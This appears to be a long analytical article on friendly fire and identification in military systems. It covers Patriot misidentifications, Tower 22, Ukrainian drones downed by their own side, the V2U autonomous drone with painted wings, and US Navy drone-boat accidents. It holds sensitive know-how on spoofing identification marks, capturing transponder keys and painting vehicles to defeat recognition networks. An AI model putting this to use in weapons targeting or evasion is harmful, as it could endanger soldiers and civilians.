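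Those results show that a largely automatic system could stop these missiles, but nobody compared it with a system under more human control. The designers had also intended the automatic protocol for a much heavier attack than nine missiles in 30 days. The missiles were relatively slow, but their short range made them harder to intercept, as did the wish to hit them at high altitude in case they carried chemical warheads.

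Lack of time was not the main problem in the two best-documented mistakes. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had about a minute to decide, and waiting for only part of it might have let the computer correct itself. The Navy's investigators thought Gettysburg's strike group had the time it needed. The need for speed is a good reason to automate defences against missiles that will arrive in seconds, but it does not justify firing immediately on a track when it is safe to wait.

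The task force recommended giving Patriot's operators more oversight and control, even though it expected future wars to be more demanding, with aircraft and missiles attacking at the same time. Operators would then have less time for each decision, and a wrong classification would have worse consequences. One compromise would be to let the computer fire automatically at ballistic missiles, which are the fastest threat and carry no pilots, and require a person's approval for anything that might be an aircraft. This would still depend on the computer to classify each track correctly, and on 2 April 2003 it apparently classified Lieutenant White's fighter as a ballistic missile.

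## Small drones mistaken by their own side: Tower 22, Ukraine and Fort Hancock

Unlike crewed military aircraft, many small drones carry no transponder, and a soldier who sees one overhead usually has no equipment to check electronically whose it is. Shooting down a friendly drone usually does less harm than sparing an enemy one, because the first mistake destroys a machine and the second may kill the soldier. Ukrainian soldiers under attack have therefore fired on drones they could not identify.

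People decided whether to fire in all the cases below. The cases are still relevant to autonomous robots, because a robot armed against drones would have to identify the same kinds of aircraft, with fewer ways of checking with nearby units whose they are.

### Why small drones are harder to identify than aircraft

Weight and power are no longer the main obstacle to fitting drones with transponders, at least for larger models. In 2021 the US Department of Defense certified a Mode 5 transponder that weighs 53 grams and draws 3.5 watts, according to Shephard Media's *DoD approves miniature IFF transponder*. On a half-hour flight it would use 1.75 watt-hours, about 2 percent of a 90 watt-hour battery. A reconnaissance drone can spare that, but a small attack drone already at its weight limit has to carry less explosive or lose range.

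In the same year a rival manufacturer, Sagetech Avionics, certified a transponder about the size of a deck of cards. In a paid article, *Certified Identify Friend or Foe Capability Expands the Use of Drones*, it declared the problem of telling friendly drones from enemy ones "now solved". But a transponder helps only if somebody challenges it, so the soldier in the article's example, who is watching a drone approach, would need an interrogator. uAvionix, which makes the 53-gram set, also introduced a receiver that listens for identity broadcasts without sending a challenge. This requires the drone to transmit unprompted, so an enemy with a suitable receiver can detect it even without being able to read the message.

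Cost is a bigger difficulty because many drones are built for one-way attacks and destroy their transponders on their first successful flight, while a fighter jet keeps its transponder for years. If an army used a million such drones a year and each transponder cost $1,000, the transponders alone would cost a billion dollars a year.

The enemy can recover drones that fail to explode, along with their transponders. If an army launches 1,000 drones a day and 1 percent land almost intact behind enemy lines, the enemy gains ten transponders a day. If the whole fleet shares a key and one captured transponder still holds it, enemy drones can pass as friendly until the key changes. Designers can make the transponder erase its keys when it crashes, but the erasing circuit may fail in the crash.

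Another option is to give each drone a private key for signing its messages. Receivers check the signatures with a matching public key, which does not help an enemy forge them. If a drone is captured, headquarters can remove it from the list of valid identities without changing any other drone's key. But the soldiers' receivers need the new list, which may not reach them while the enemy is jamming their radios.

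If a drone has no transponder, its radio signal can help identify it. Detectors compare the signal with a library of known ones, as Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Why counter-drone systems need to detect what they don't recognize* explains. A match may reveal the type of drone or the communications protocol, but not the owner if both sides have bought the same commercial radio. An unfamiliar signal may come from equipment unrelated to drones.

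Jamming can remove even this evidence. A jammer transmits noise on the frequencies that a drone uses, which blocks its pilot's commands. If the noise also covers the identification signal, the drone's own side cannot identify it either. Forces often jam their own drones. Baker reported in Business Insider that Ukraine's Shark reconnaissance drones and Russia's Zala drones use the same frequencies, so Ukrainian units trying to stop a Zala sometimes disable a Shark.

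Fibre-optic drones avoid jamming because the pilot controls them through a thin cable that unwinds behind them. They also emit no radio signal for an enemy to detect. A Ukrainian drone engineer told the Pulitzer Center that a receiver tuned to an ordinary drone's frequency can show where it is, but that this does not work with fibre-optic drones. *20% to 70%* (Vivdych, 2026) reports that by September 2026 they made up 70 percent of the drones used by Ukraine's National Guard, up from about a fifth. If they carried radio transponders to identify them, an enemy could detect that signal. The pilot's station could instead report the drone's position over a network, but identification would then depend on the pilot's connection to other friendly forces.

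### Tower 22, January 2024

Tower 22 was an American outpost of about 350 troops in Jordan, near the borders with Syria and Iraq. On 28 January 2024 an attack drone struck its living quarters, killing three soldiers and wounding more than 70 people. The US government blamed militias backed by Iran.

The next day, two unnamed American officials said that an American drone had been returning to the base as the enemy drone flew in low, and that personnel there might have confused the two (Baldor and Madhani, *Drone that killed US troops may have been mistaken for friendly*, 2024). As a result, the officials said, nobody tried to shoot down the enemy drone. Other outlets repeated this, including PBS NewsHour in *Enemy drone that killed American troops in Jordan* (2024), but their stories came from the same Associated Press report and added no independent support.

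The Daily Caller News Foundation soon relayed a second explanation from the Washington Post, which reported that early findings of the military's inquiry suggested the drone had flown too low for the base's systems to detect. If so, the crew did not misidentify the drone, because they never detected it.

The Army's full investigation does not fully support either version. The Washington Post obtained the report under the Freedom of Information Act, and Stars and Stripes (2025) carried the Post's account. At 5:30 a.m. the watch team saw an American drone finish a surveillance flight. A minute later an unknown object appeared on the screen, approaching from the south. The team was following the American drone with a powerful camera as it landed. Nobody assessed the unknown object as a threat, and it exploded about four minutes later.

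The investigators blamed the crew's "failure to interrogate or assess the unidentified aircraft". Members of the crew said they had not seen a drone on their screens, only two objects that they took for birds or thought too far away to matter. Some said that watching the American drone land might have distracted them. That drone therefore contributed to the disaster, probably by distracting the crew from the attacker, but the investigators did not report in the published findings that anyone mistook one drone for the other. The Army withheld more than half of the report's 4,500 pages, which could still contain evidence for the first account.

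The claim that confusion prevented a shootdown is even weaker, because Tower 22 had no weapon for shooting down drones, only electronic systems meant to disable them or disrupt their course. Four months earlier, Army Central, the headquarters for operations in the Middle East, had refused a request for an air defence system that could shoot down drones, because only one was available and troops in the United States needed it for training. The Army had also denied a request for a better radar.

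A working IFF system might not have saved the three soldiers. It would have labelled the returning drone a friend and left the other contact unknown, but the screen already showed an unknown object, and the crew had no rule for responding to one. About 90 minutes before the strike, they had received a warning that militias were discussing an attack online. An enlisted leader rather than an officer was in charge of the shift, and the investigators found that the crew "did not feel fully empowered to make important decisions".

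An order to take cover would have required much less certainty than a shot. The rule that compares the harm of the two errors also applies to alarms. If failing to warn of a real attack is 1,000 times as bad as waking the base for nothing, the crew should sound the alarm whenever the probability of an attack exceeds about 0.1 percent. Frequent false alarms would eventually become more harmful, because tired soldiers would stop running to the bunkers. But with a specific warning and an unexplained track heading for the base that morning, the case for an alarm was strong.

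Software could have watched both tracks at once, and it would not have tired towards the end of a 12-hour shift. But it would still have relied on radars that could not distinguish drones from other objects. A sentry robot connected to those radars might have warned the base in time. If the robot had also been allowed to shoot at unknown tracks, it would have had to tell the attacker apart from birds and from any American drone that failed to answer.

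### How Ukrainian soldiers destroy their own drones

Soldiers on the Ukrainian front often face too many drones to keep track of, whereas the watch at Tower 22 saw few. Business Insider reported in May 2026 that Ukrainian soldiers sometimes felt they had no choice but to shoot at any drone they saw, jam every radio-controlled drone nearby or cut the cables of fibre-optic ones. The Ukrainian news agency UNIAN and the Polish article *Ukraińscy żołnierze niszczą własną broń. Robią to w jednym celu* (Polsat News, 2026) relayed the report.

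Shooting at least targets a single drone. Mykyta Rozhkov of Frontline Robotics, a Ukrainian drone maker, told Business Insider that if something like a drone is flying towards you and less than 100 metres away, it may be better to shoot it down. At 100 kilometres an hour, a drone covers that distance in under four seconds. A soldier cannot look up a flight plan in that time, and a robot could check the plan only if it already had it. Rozhkov considered losing friendly drones this way justified, although he named friendly fire and friendly jamming among the main causes of equipment losses at the front.

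Soldiers can jam drones without making a decision about any particular one. Jamming affects every drone that uses the chosen frequencies, including friendly ones far beyond the unit under attack, but not fibre-optic drones. UNIAN distinguishes accidental from deliberate jamming, and adds that soldiers may panic in battle and jam everything.

Soldiers cut cables with scissors, knives or their bare hands. They cannot tell from a cable on the ground which side's pilot is at the other end, and following it to find out may be dangerous. One soldier said that everyone in his unit carried scissors. Lenta.ru's *Украинские солдаты начали сбивать собственные дроны* (2026), a Russian report on an earlier Business Insider article, says that commanders order soldiers to bring down all drones regardless of side. That may be true of some units, but a Russian outlet has an interest in presenting Ukrainian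 troops as disorganised, and the later Ukrainian and Polish accounts describe soldiers making the choice themselves under pressure.

Ground robots seem to have less of this problem. DevDroid, a Ukrainian company that makes them, told Business Insider that there had been friendly-fire mistakes, which its research director called small accidents, but that it did not think soldiers deliberately fired on its robots out of confusion. A manufacturer may not hear of every loss. Still, a ground robot moves slowly, which gives nearby troops more time to identify it, and it usually sets out from its own lines, which helps them tell whose it is. Two armed patrol robots would also have more time, but they would lack that clue if they met somewhere neither expected the other to be.

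#### Figures for the losses

UNIAN says it is unclear how many Ukrainian drones are brought down by their own side. The highest published estimate, reported by dev.ua and The Odessa Journal, is that Ukraine's own jamming, air defences and interceptors caused up to 50 percent of Ukrainian drone losses before the country introduced UA DroneID, an identification system for drones, in 2023. Both outlets were relaying a presentation of the system at a 2025 defence technology exhibition, where its supporters had a reason to stress how bad the earlier losses had been. "Up to" may also describe the worst unit or month rather than the average.

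The 50 percent figure also covers only drones that were shot down or jammed, not those that reached their targets or crashed because of a faulty motor. If one side sends out 100 drones and 30 are shot down or jammed, 15 of those by its own troops, friendly fire has brought down 15 percent of the drones it sent.

Vladyslav Voloshyn, a spokesman for Ukraine's Southern Defence Forces, said that Russian troops shot down one in six of their own drones and lost nearly one in four to technical problems and manufacturing defects. He based this on intercepted Russian communications, according to Censor.NET's *Fiber-optic cable breaks, manufacturing defects, and "friendly fire"*. Outsiders cannot check which conversations the Ukrainians intercepted or how they counted the losses. The one-in-six figure is also not comparable with the Ukrainian 50 percent, since it is apparently a share of a different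 total.

Reward payments may further distort the Russian numbers. UNITED24 Media's *Russian Forces Shoot Down Own Drones, Then Claim Them as Trophies*, a Ukrainian account of an April 2026 report by The Moscow Times, describes soldiers who shoot down Russian drones and claim a reward by presenting them as Ukrainian. Such a scheme gives a soldier who is unsure about a drone a reason to fire, and then a reason to hide the mistake. If an army with such a scheme trained its robots on records of confirmed enemy drone shootdowns, the training data would include some of its own drones labelled as enemy.

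### Flight notices and the Delta map

Ukrainian drone pilots sometimes message neighbouring units before a flight to say when and in which direction the drone will pass. A soldier who then sees a drone on that course at that time has some reason not to shoot at it. This method requires no equipment on the drone, and it works for fibre-optic models. It still works if the radios fail after the message has arrived.

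Notices help only the people who receive them, and Russia's mobile fire groups, the vehicle crews that hunt drones, often do not know the flight paths of friendly drones, according to UNITED24 Media. A drone that leaves ten minutes late can also arrive after its safe period has ended. A longer period allows for delays but gives the enemy more time to get through, because an enemy drone that happens to follow the announced course during that period looks friendly.

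Delta, Ukraine's battle management system, replaces many separate messages with one shared map. Soldiers can follow the battlefield in real time on a phone or tablet (Легалов and Барышников, 2026, *Дроны, "Дельта" и другие*). One layer of the map tracks Ukrainian drones. UA DroneID supplies data for this layer by transmitting each drone's telemetry and mission information as it flies. Aerorozvidka and Cossack Labs developed UA DroneID with help from the defence and digital ministries.

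Ukraine tested the system along the whole front in 2023, and the Ministry of Defence tried it in combat with attack drones before signing a memorandum on its development, according to ITC.ua. At a NATO exercise, a German-made Vector reconnaissance drone flew six missions a day with the system, The Odessa Journal reported. These tests show that drones can report to the map, but not how many friendly drones the system has saved. Measuring that would require loss figures from similar units with and without it.

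In May 2026 the US Army Secretary, Daniel Driscoll, told a Senate committee that Delta fully integrated every drone, sensor and weapon platform into a single network. This is hard to take literally, because Business Insider reported the same month that soldiers were cutting drone cables without knowing whose they were. They would have little reason to do that if they could all see every Ukrainian drone on a reliable map.

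For a friendly drone to appear correctly on the map, its position has to be sent from the drone to its pilot's station, then to Delta's servers, then to the gunner's device. If any of these links fails, the drone's marker disappears or stops moving. A missing marker is no better evidence that a drone is hostile than a missing reply to an IFF challenge, but it can seem more convincing because the rest of the map is still visible.

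Old markers can also cause mistakes. A drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour travels about 1.7 kilometres in a minute, so if its last report is a minute old, it could be anywhere within that distance of its marker. A robot that treats every drone in this circle as friendly may spare an enemy, but if it accepts only drones very close to the marker, it may shoot down the friendly drone that sent the report. More frequent reports shrink the circle but increase radio traffic.

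Jamming is likely to be heaviest during an attack, when soldiers most need the map, and it can hide the same friendly drones from many units at once. An armed robot that relied on Delta would need to track the age of its data and, once updates stopped, no longer treat a missing marker as evidence that a drone was not friendly. It would then have only its own sensors to rely on.

### The lasers at El Paso and Fort Hancock, February 2026

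In late February 2026 the US military used a laser to shoot down a drone belonging to Customs and Border Protection (CBP), the federal border agency, near Fort Hancock, a small community about 50 miles southeast of El Paso. Nobody appears to have been jamming communications in the Texas cases, and the military and CBP could have telephoned each other.

The weapon was LOCUST, an anti-drone laser made by AeroVironment, according to *Drone That LOCUST Laser Shot Down On Border Was Small* (Altman and Newdick, 2026). In a joint statement, the Pentagon, CBP and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which controls civilian airspace, said that the military had acted against a "seemingly threatening" drone in military airspace, far from populated areas and commercial aircraft. They did not say whose drone it was, but members of Congress did.

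About two weeks earlier, CBP itself had fired a laser borrowed from the Army near Fort Bliss, an Army base at El Paso. CBP did not coordinate with the FAA beforehand, according to unnamed sources cited in *Our heads are exploding* (Funk and Toropin, 2026), and the FAA closed the airspace around the city of nearly 700,000 people for several hours.

| | Near El Paso | Near Fort Hancock |
|---|---|---|
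| Who fired | CBP, with a laser on loan from the Army | The US military |
| What they fired at | An object that CBP took for a cartel's drone; several reports say it was a party balloon | A small CBP drone |
| Result | Disputed: Funk and Toropin say nothing was hit, while Altman and Newdick cite reports that the object came down | The drone came down |
| Who knew beforehand | Not the FAA, according to unnamed sources | Not public |
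| Effect on flights | Closure of El Paso's airspace, with cancellations | A smaller closure that did not affect commercial flights |

The disagreement over El Paso may be partly about words. Someone who means that the laser hit no drone could say that it hit nothing, even if it brought down a balloon. Neither account settles this. In both accounts CBP fired the laser, so people who claim that the military fired both lasers are probably confusing the weapon's owner with its user.

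The sources also differ on a smaller point, the date of the Fort Hancock shot. Altman and Newdick give Wednesday 25 February, and Funk and Toropin give Thursday 26 February. An earlier version of the Associated Press story, OPB's *US military used laser to take down Border Protection drone, lawmakers say* (2026), uses Thursday only for the lawmakers' announcement. The later date may therefore be an editing error, and Wednesday is more likely.

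None of these accounts gives the drone's model or price. Altman and Newdick report that it was small, so price estimates based on the large Reaper aircraft that CBP also flies would be far too high.

The most important unknown is still whether CBP had told the laser's crew about the flight. The law requires the military to notify the FAA formally when it acts against a drone in American airspace, and lawmakers were officially informed, but a crew would not learn from either notice which friendly drones to expect. Three senior House Democrats blamed poor coordination and said the administration had sidestepped a bill to train operators and improve communication between the agencies. Their explanation is plausible, but they were political opponents of the administration and had not published an investigation. Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy had earlier denied that a communication problem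 caused the trouble at El Paso.

The crew had reasons to suspect a hostile drone. Officials told Congress they had detected more than 27,000 drones within 500 metres of the southern border in the second half of 2024, or about 150 a day, and cartels use drones to carry drugs and watch border agents. But that count does not show what share of the drones near Fort Hancock were friendly, which could have been high if CBP often flew its own there.

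Afterwards the FAA expanded its flight restrictions around Fort Hancock until 24 June. Medical and rescue flights could still enter if they contacted air traffic controllers in Albuquerque, who would coordinate with the military task force on the border. A similar call before each CBP drone flight would be a simple safeguard, provided the message reached the laser's crew. The call would be just as useful for an automated laser, which would otherwise detect only a small unidentified drone inside military airspace.

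### What identification equipment still cannot do

Russia has also begun to test IFF for drones. Militarnyi's *Russia begins testing IFF system for drones* quotes Yaroslav Honchar, who also described UA DroneID to the outlet, as saying that the system's main purpose is to coordinate drones with Russian aircraft and avoid mid-air accidents. This is easier than telling infantry which drones to spare, because aircraft already have the power and space for identification equipment and there are far fewer of them than soldiers.

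The U.S. Army's *3rd Combat Aviation Brigade Innovates Airspace Management for Congested Battlespace* describes the need to keep thousands of small drones clear of attack and transport helicopters. Coordination can keep friendly aircraft and friendly drones apart, but it does not cover enemy drones, because the enemy does not share its flight plans. Lieutenant Colonel Joseph Imbraico, who trains units in Germany, said of enemy and unknown drones that "we just don't know where they are at any given time" (U.S. Army's *Army summit presents lessons learned, identifies hurdles of the drone dominant future*).

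Better sensors may help reduce these mistakes. DroneShield, a maker of counter-drone equipment, planned to introduce software in 2026 that creates a new signature when it detects an unfamiliar radio signal and gives a confidence level for the match, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics. Operators can then compare the signal with radar tracks and camera images. The software still cannot detect drones controlled through a fibre-optic cable, which do not need a radio link.

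Soldiers would have reason to shoot at some friendly drones even if they could identify every drone perfectly. An attack drone that has lost its pilot's signal may fall on its own side's trench, and one that chooses its own targets may pick the wrong vehicle. In both cases, the drone's transponder would still correctly identify it as friendly. Rozhkov's advice about anything within 100 metres is based on danger, so it makes sense whether the drone is an enemy's or a friendly one out of control.

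Armies could reduce such encounters by forbidding their armed drones to fly directly at friendly positions and by giving returning drones a fixed approach that ends at a safe distance. A drone that broke these rules would be either hostile or faulty, and nearby soldiers or robots could defend themselves without determining which. To follow the rules, a drone needs the locations of its own troops, but after a long period of jamming, its data on them may be as outdated as their information about the drone.

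## A Russian drone said to recognise its group by painted wings

The V2U, a Russian attack drone first used in combat in February 2025, is reportedly designed to fly without a pilot and attacks in groups. The Ukrainian radio specialist Serhii Beskrestnov, better known as Flash, believes the drones in a group recognise one another by colours painted on their wings. If he is right, these autonomous weapons identify one another by sight, without a transponder or a shared map.

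### What investigators found inside the V2U

On 9 June 2025 Ukraine's military intelligence directorate, HUR, published an analysis of the V2U's components, which Interfax-Ukraine's *Defense intelligence publishes data on new Russian strike UAV with AI* (2025) summarises. The drone carries a Chinese minicomputer built around a Jetson Orin, a module from the American company Nvidia that can run neural networks on board. HUR stated without qualification that the drone can search for and select targets autonomously.

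HUR was less certain about navigation. The drone has only one satellite positioning module, and HUR thought this probably meant Russia had given up on satellite navigation where Ukraine jams it. Instead, the V2U "presumably" compares its camera view with photographs of the area loaded before launch. It also has a downward-pointing laser sensor. Long War Journal's *Ukrainian intelligence details Russia's new V2U autonomous loitering munition* reports Beskrestnov's view that this sensor may help the drone find its position from the shape of the terrain.

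HUR found that these early V2Us carried a mobile network modem with a Ukrainian SIM card, so an operator could still watch through the camera and steer. But in September 2025 Beskrestnov reported that at least three recovered drones had no modem, according to Mezha's *Enemy AI drone V2U now able to operate completely without communication*. *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, from the Washington research centre CSIS, describes modems in V2Us intercepted in June and July 2025 but no external communications in those from October and November.

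The missing modem is the best evidence of autonomy, because nobody can steer a drone that has no receiver. It does not prove that the software chose a target, since such a drone could also fly to a stored position and dive there.

Some later V2Us may have a link again. Militarnyi's *Russian V2U Drone Equipped with Chinese Mesh Modem to Increase Efficiency* includes a February 2026 photograph of a modem that Beskrestnov reported on a V2U. In a mesh network, each drone relays messages for the others, so an operator can control drones beyond the range of a single radio. The modem could also let drones report their positions to one another, which would reduce their need for painted wings.

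### Seven drones over Velykyi Burluk

On 24 May 2025 Beskrestnov described an attack on Velykyi Burluk, a village in the Kharkiv region. Seven V2Us apparently detected a cluster of vehicles near a parcel office and people at a nearby market. They formed a circle over the village and then dived. He said coloured wings helped the drones recognise each other and stay in formation.

Accounts of his post differ over the colours. Long War Journal describes distinct colours on the drones' wings, while Calibre Defence's *Russia's V2U autonomous drone is striking targets in Ukraine* mentions markings on only one of the seven. A single coloured drone could serve as a leader for the rest to follow, but drones need different colours to tell one another apart. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025) describes another group, observed on 18 May, whose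 six drones had different-coloured wings.

Beskrestnov, who has inspected recovered V2Us, published photographs of the paint, so its existence is not in doubt, but its purpose is his inference. HUR did not address whether V2Us work together as a swarm. The Institute for the Study of War attributes the sighting of 18 May to a Ukrainian expert in electronic warfare, who is almost certainly Beskrestnov, so its report is not independent support. CSIS lists coordination by visual markings among the behaviour observed on the battlefield in its summary, but in its main text, which is the better guide, it calls the idea "inferential" and says that nobody can confirm it.

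CSIS nevertheless concluded that the drones in the May attack made decisions as a group, but there are simpler explanations. Seven drones with the same software, launched along the same route, would see the same cars and react the same way without communicating. If each one circled before diving, they would look like a formation from the ground. The drones may also have had modems, since V2Us intercepted in June and July still carried them. An operator could then have picked the market, or the drones could have exchanged messages by radio, as Long War Journal presumed. The launch crew might simply use the colours to tell which drone has which version of the software.

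Engineers could find out whether the drone recognises painted wings by running its software on video of coloured and plain wings and checking whether the steering commands change. CSIS mentions an analysis of recovered software, but cites it as evidence that Russia plans cargo versions, not that the software recognises wings.

The evidence that V2Us select their own targets is stronger, though still incomplete. HUR says they can, and the Institute for the Study of War relays reports that no operator has to authorise the final strike. CSIS judges that Russia has "likely" fielded a fully autonomous drone. The Institute for the Study of War also found that neither side was using AI drones at scale in early June 2025, when Russia was reportedly launching 30 to 50 V2Us a day in test groups of two to six. This is compatible with the CSIS judgement, which was published the following year and concerned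 whether such a drone existed, not how common it was.

### What a painted mark can and cannot do

Suppose six drones each have a different pair of wing colours, and each drone's software stores all six pairs before launch. A neural network searches the camera image and draws a labelled box around each object it recognises. CSIS reports that the V2U runs YOLOv5, a widely available network of this kind. The box's position in the image gives the direction to a neighbour, and the box's width gives the distance, because every V2U has a 1.2-metre wingspan. If the box grows, the drones are getting closer, and the software steers the drone away.

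Recognising painted wings requires no radio signal that an enemy could jam or detect. It also requires no delivery of cryptographic keys, and the paint costs almost nothing. The software can also remove anything it labels as a member of the group from its list of targets. This would matter little to a V2U, whose targets are on the ground, but two armed patrol robots could use marks to avoid targeting each other.

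The method quickly becomes less effective with distance. In the image from a hypothetical camera 1,920 pixels wide with a 60-degree field of view, an object w metres wide at a distance of d metres covers about 1,660 × w / d pixels. At 50 metres, a V2U's wingspan covers 40 pixels and a 20-centimetre band of paint covers about 7. At 200 metres, the wingspan covers 10 pixels and the band fewer than 2, too few to show a pattern. Mismeasuring the wingspan by one pixel changes the estimated distance by just over a metre at 50 metres and by about 20 metres at 200 metres. A Ukrainian manufacturer cited by the Institute for the Study of War said that the cameras on small piloted drones could not recognise targets at 500 metres.

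Paint on top of a wing is invisible to a drone at the same height, and from 10 degrees above the plane of the wing, the painted surface appears at only 17 percent of its full area. CSIS describes V2Us flying at staggered heights to keep one another in view, which would make the paint easier to see. At night, colours fade whatever the height, and a thermal camera registers heat rather than colour. A missing mark, like a silent transponder, does not show that a drone is an enemy.

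Painted marks are the easiest kind to spoof, because anyone with a camera and some paint can copy them. Changing the colours before each flight would defeat an enemy who works from old photographs or wrecks, but not one who films the group in the air. Beskrestnov has said that Russia is training V2Us to dodge the small drones that Ukraine sends to intercept them. If the software made no attempt to dodge anything in the group's colours, a Ukrainian crew could paint an interceptor to match and fly it into the group.

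Even a genuine mark does not show whether a drone is working properly or has chosen the right target. A V2U's wings look the same when its navigation is off by a kilometre or its software has mistaken a delivery van for a military truck. If Beskrestnov's account is correct, the markings worked as intended at Velykyi Burluk, but the group dived on a market.

### Trucks painted to defeat recognition

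In 2026 Russian military trucks began to appear with black and white stripes, and some with swirling patterns. A striped truck is easy for a person to see, but Euromaidan Press' *Russia paints military trucks with zebra stripes to confuse Ukrainian drone AI* cites experts interviewed by Radio Free Europe/Radio Liberty who think the paint is meant for computers.

A recognition network learns from thousands of labelled photographs. Geert De Cubber of Belgium's Royal Military Academy explained that it learns to associate a type of vehicle with certain shapes, textures, colours and markings. Russian trucks tend to share the same camouflage, so the network may rely partly on that. Stripes on a truck hide the familiar colours and add edges that no truck in the training photographs had. The network may report the truck with low confidence or miss it.

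Nobody quoted in the article gave a measured effect. To measure one, someone would have to film striped and plain trucks of the same model at the same distances and in the same light, run the footage through Ukrainian drones' software, and compare how often it detects each. Even a large difference might not save many trucks. A spokesperson for Brave1, Ukraine's defence innovation platform, said that a human always authorises a drone strike, and an operator watching the video may notice a striped truck that the software missed.

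Any benefit may also be brief, because the software can detect striped trucks again once Ukrainian developers add pictures of them to the training data. If only Russia paints its trucks this way, the stripes could even become a reliable sign that a truck is Russian. Russia can then change the pattern, and the developers have to collect new pictures.

Such paint could also cause friendly fire. If a Russian drone had learned to spare Russian trucks from photographs of ordinary green ones, new stripes that confuse Ukrainian drones could also stop it from recognising a truck as Russian. There are no reports that this has happened. A fleet of robots that recognises its members by their appearance would run the same risk whenever someone repainted one or mud covered its markings. It would be safer to update the software on every robot before repainting any of them, but this is difficult if some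 are out of contact.

### When nobody can recall the drone

A V2U flies at about 60 kilometres an hour for up to an hour, according to HUR's figures. One launched at a crossroads 40 kilometres away arrives 40 minutes later. In that time Russian troops may capture the crossroads, or civilians may gather there. An operator with a working link could call off the attack, but a drone without a receiver will still attack whatever its software selects.

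According to the weapons technology expert Amy McAuliffe, Russia defines human control as the ability to set a system's parameters or deactivate it, and does not require a person to verify each target. Nobody can deactivate a V2U that has no receiver, so its crew can control it only through the parameters they set before launch.

It is unclear whether the attack on the market was an error. Long War Journal suggests that the software may have been unable to distinguish civilian targets from military ones, or that its designers may have programmed it to treat civilian vehicles as legitimate targets because soldiers often use them. Calibre Defence notes that it would be very hard for a drone to distinguish a soldier's car from a civilian's without seeing people in uniform get in. If the designers had accepted the risk of hitting civilians, the operator might not have stopped the attack even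 with a working radio link, because they would have had no reason to object.

No published account gives a casualty figure for the seven-drone attack. CSIS mentions civilian casualties from the V2U but gives no number. OECD's *Russian AI Drone V2U Autonomously Attacks Civilians in Ukraine* (2025), an entry in a database of AI incidents, classifies the harm as death and injury. But its summaries are AI-generated and based on six Ukrainian news articles, three of which name Beskrestnov in their headlines.

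Other attacks on Velykyi Burluk that year are easy to confuse with this one. Kyiv Post reported that a strike on 3 May injured two women, aged 86 and 72. *Russians hit Velykyi Burluk in Kharkiv Oblast with drones* (Balachuk, 2025) reports that a drone attack on the market on 22 July injured one person. Neither report mentions the V2U. The gas station deaths in Zaporizhzhia do not belong in the count either, because McAuliffe does not name the type of drone. Beskrestnov has said that Russia used V2Us against gas stations in Kharkiv in May 2026 (Gwara Media, *Russia outperforms Ukraine in AI-driven drone warfare, expert says*, 2026).

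A drone's mistake can do more harm when the rest of its group follows it. Suppose that each of seven drones has a 5 percent chance of mistaking a market for a military target, and that their errors are independent. If each acts alone, an average of 0.35 drones attack. If all seven follow the first one that reports a target, the chance that the whole group attacks is 1 − 0.95⁷, or about 30 percent, and the average rises to 2.1 drones. Requiring four of the seven to agree would cut the chance of a group attack to about 0.02 percent. But drones with the same software looking at the same market will tend to make the same mistake, so the vote would give much less protection than this figure suggests.

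Designers can limit the damage by setting a boundary and a time limit before launch. The boundary depends on the drone's navigation, and Calibre Defence points out that navigation by camera becomes unreliable where fighting has changed the ground. If the software is wrong about the drone's position by three kilometres, the boundary will be off by the same distance. A time limit is more dependable because it needs only a clock, but a drone can still make many mistakes within an hour.

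People on the ground can still shoot the drone down after launch. Militarnyi's *'Dronefall' has reached the latest Russian V2U drones* reports that Ukrainian crews did so with interceptor drones in June 2025. Russian troops who wanted to stop a faulty V2U would also have to shoot it down, and the painted wings would not show them which drone in the group was faulty.

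## US Navy drone boats that collided in a test

A faulty machine can endanger its own group even when nobody doubts whose side it is on. In July 2025, during a US Navy test off California, an unmanned boat stalled and another in the same exercise ran into it at high speed. No deception was involved. A robot has to know a peer's identity, state and intent, and in this case only the state of the stalled boat had changed.

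### What the video shows and what sources said

Reuters revealed the collision a month later in *The US Navy is building a drone fleet to take on China* (2025). One boat stopped unexpectedly, and while officials tried to fix a software glitch, another struck its starboard side, vaulted over the deck and crashed back into the water. The Maritime Executive's *New Video Shows Rare Drone-on-Drone Boat Collision off California* (2025) adds that the moving boat hit a wave just before impact, rode up over the other's foredeck and appeared to continue on course.

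The video leaves little doubt that the collision happened. Two sources verified it for Reuters, the landscape matched terrain imagery, and one boat carried the name GARC-096. BlackSea Technologies builds the GARC (Global Autonomous Reconnaissance Craft), a 16-foot boat, and a rival company, Saronic, built the other boat. The Maritime Executive judged from the footage that the GARC had hit a drifting Saronic Corsair, but neither company had confirmed this.

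The explanation of the cause comes from one unnamed person with direct knowledge, who told Reuters that faulty software and human mistakes had contributed to both this collision and an accident in June. The person said part of the problem was that the boats' own systems and separate autonomy software had failed to communicate properly. This seems to refer to the connection between a boat and the program that controls it, not to messages between the two boats. It is not public whether the boats exchanged messages at all, how fast the GARC was going, or whether software or a remote operator was steering it.

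The Navy, Saronic and BlackSea declined to comment. The Pentagon did not answer questions about the cause and described its drone testing as "competitive and iterative". According to two unnamed people, the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that had acquired technology for the tests, afterwards paused a contract with L3Harris worth nearly $20 million. L3Harris supplied control software for some of the boats and said it stood behind the safety of its product. The pause does not show that L3Harris software was running either boat in the collision.

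### The captain thrown into the water

On the afternoon of 23 June 2025, crewed boats were towing autonomous ones out of Channel Islands Harbor when one of the autonomous boats accelerated and capsized the boat towing it. Rescuers recovered the captain, who declined medical attention. A Navy spokesperson quoted in DefenseScoop's *Navy experiment cut short after unmanned vessel flipped a support boat* said a preliminary investigation pointed to an "inadvertent command" that turned the engine on. The Navy would not confirm that the boat was a GARC or say whether a person or a malfunction produced the command.

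The journalist Katrina Manson gives a fuller account in her 2026 book *Project Maven*, quoted in Isegoria's *The autonomy software wasn’t supposed to be enabled* (2026). She writes that an operator on the dock mistakenly sent the boat, a GARC running L3Harris software, a message disabling the lock that kept it out of autonomous mode. Once in that mode, the boat had to keep 80 metres away from all other objects, so it sped off while still tied to the towboat. It swerved until the towboat capsized, then turned and sped back, for reasons that remain unclear. Another captain put his boat in its way while a third towboat picked up the man in the water. L3Harris said the operator was not its employee.

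The tow rope was presumably shorter than 80 metres. If so, the boat could not have obeyed its distance rule while under tow, and software without information about the tow would have treated the towboat as another obstacle.

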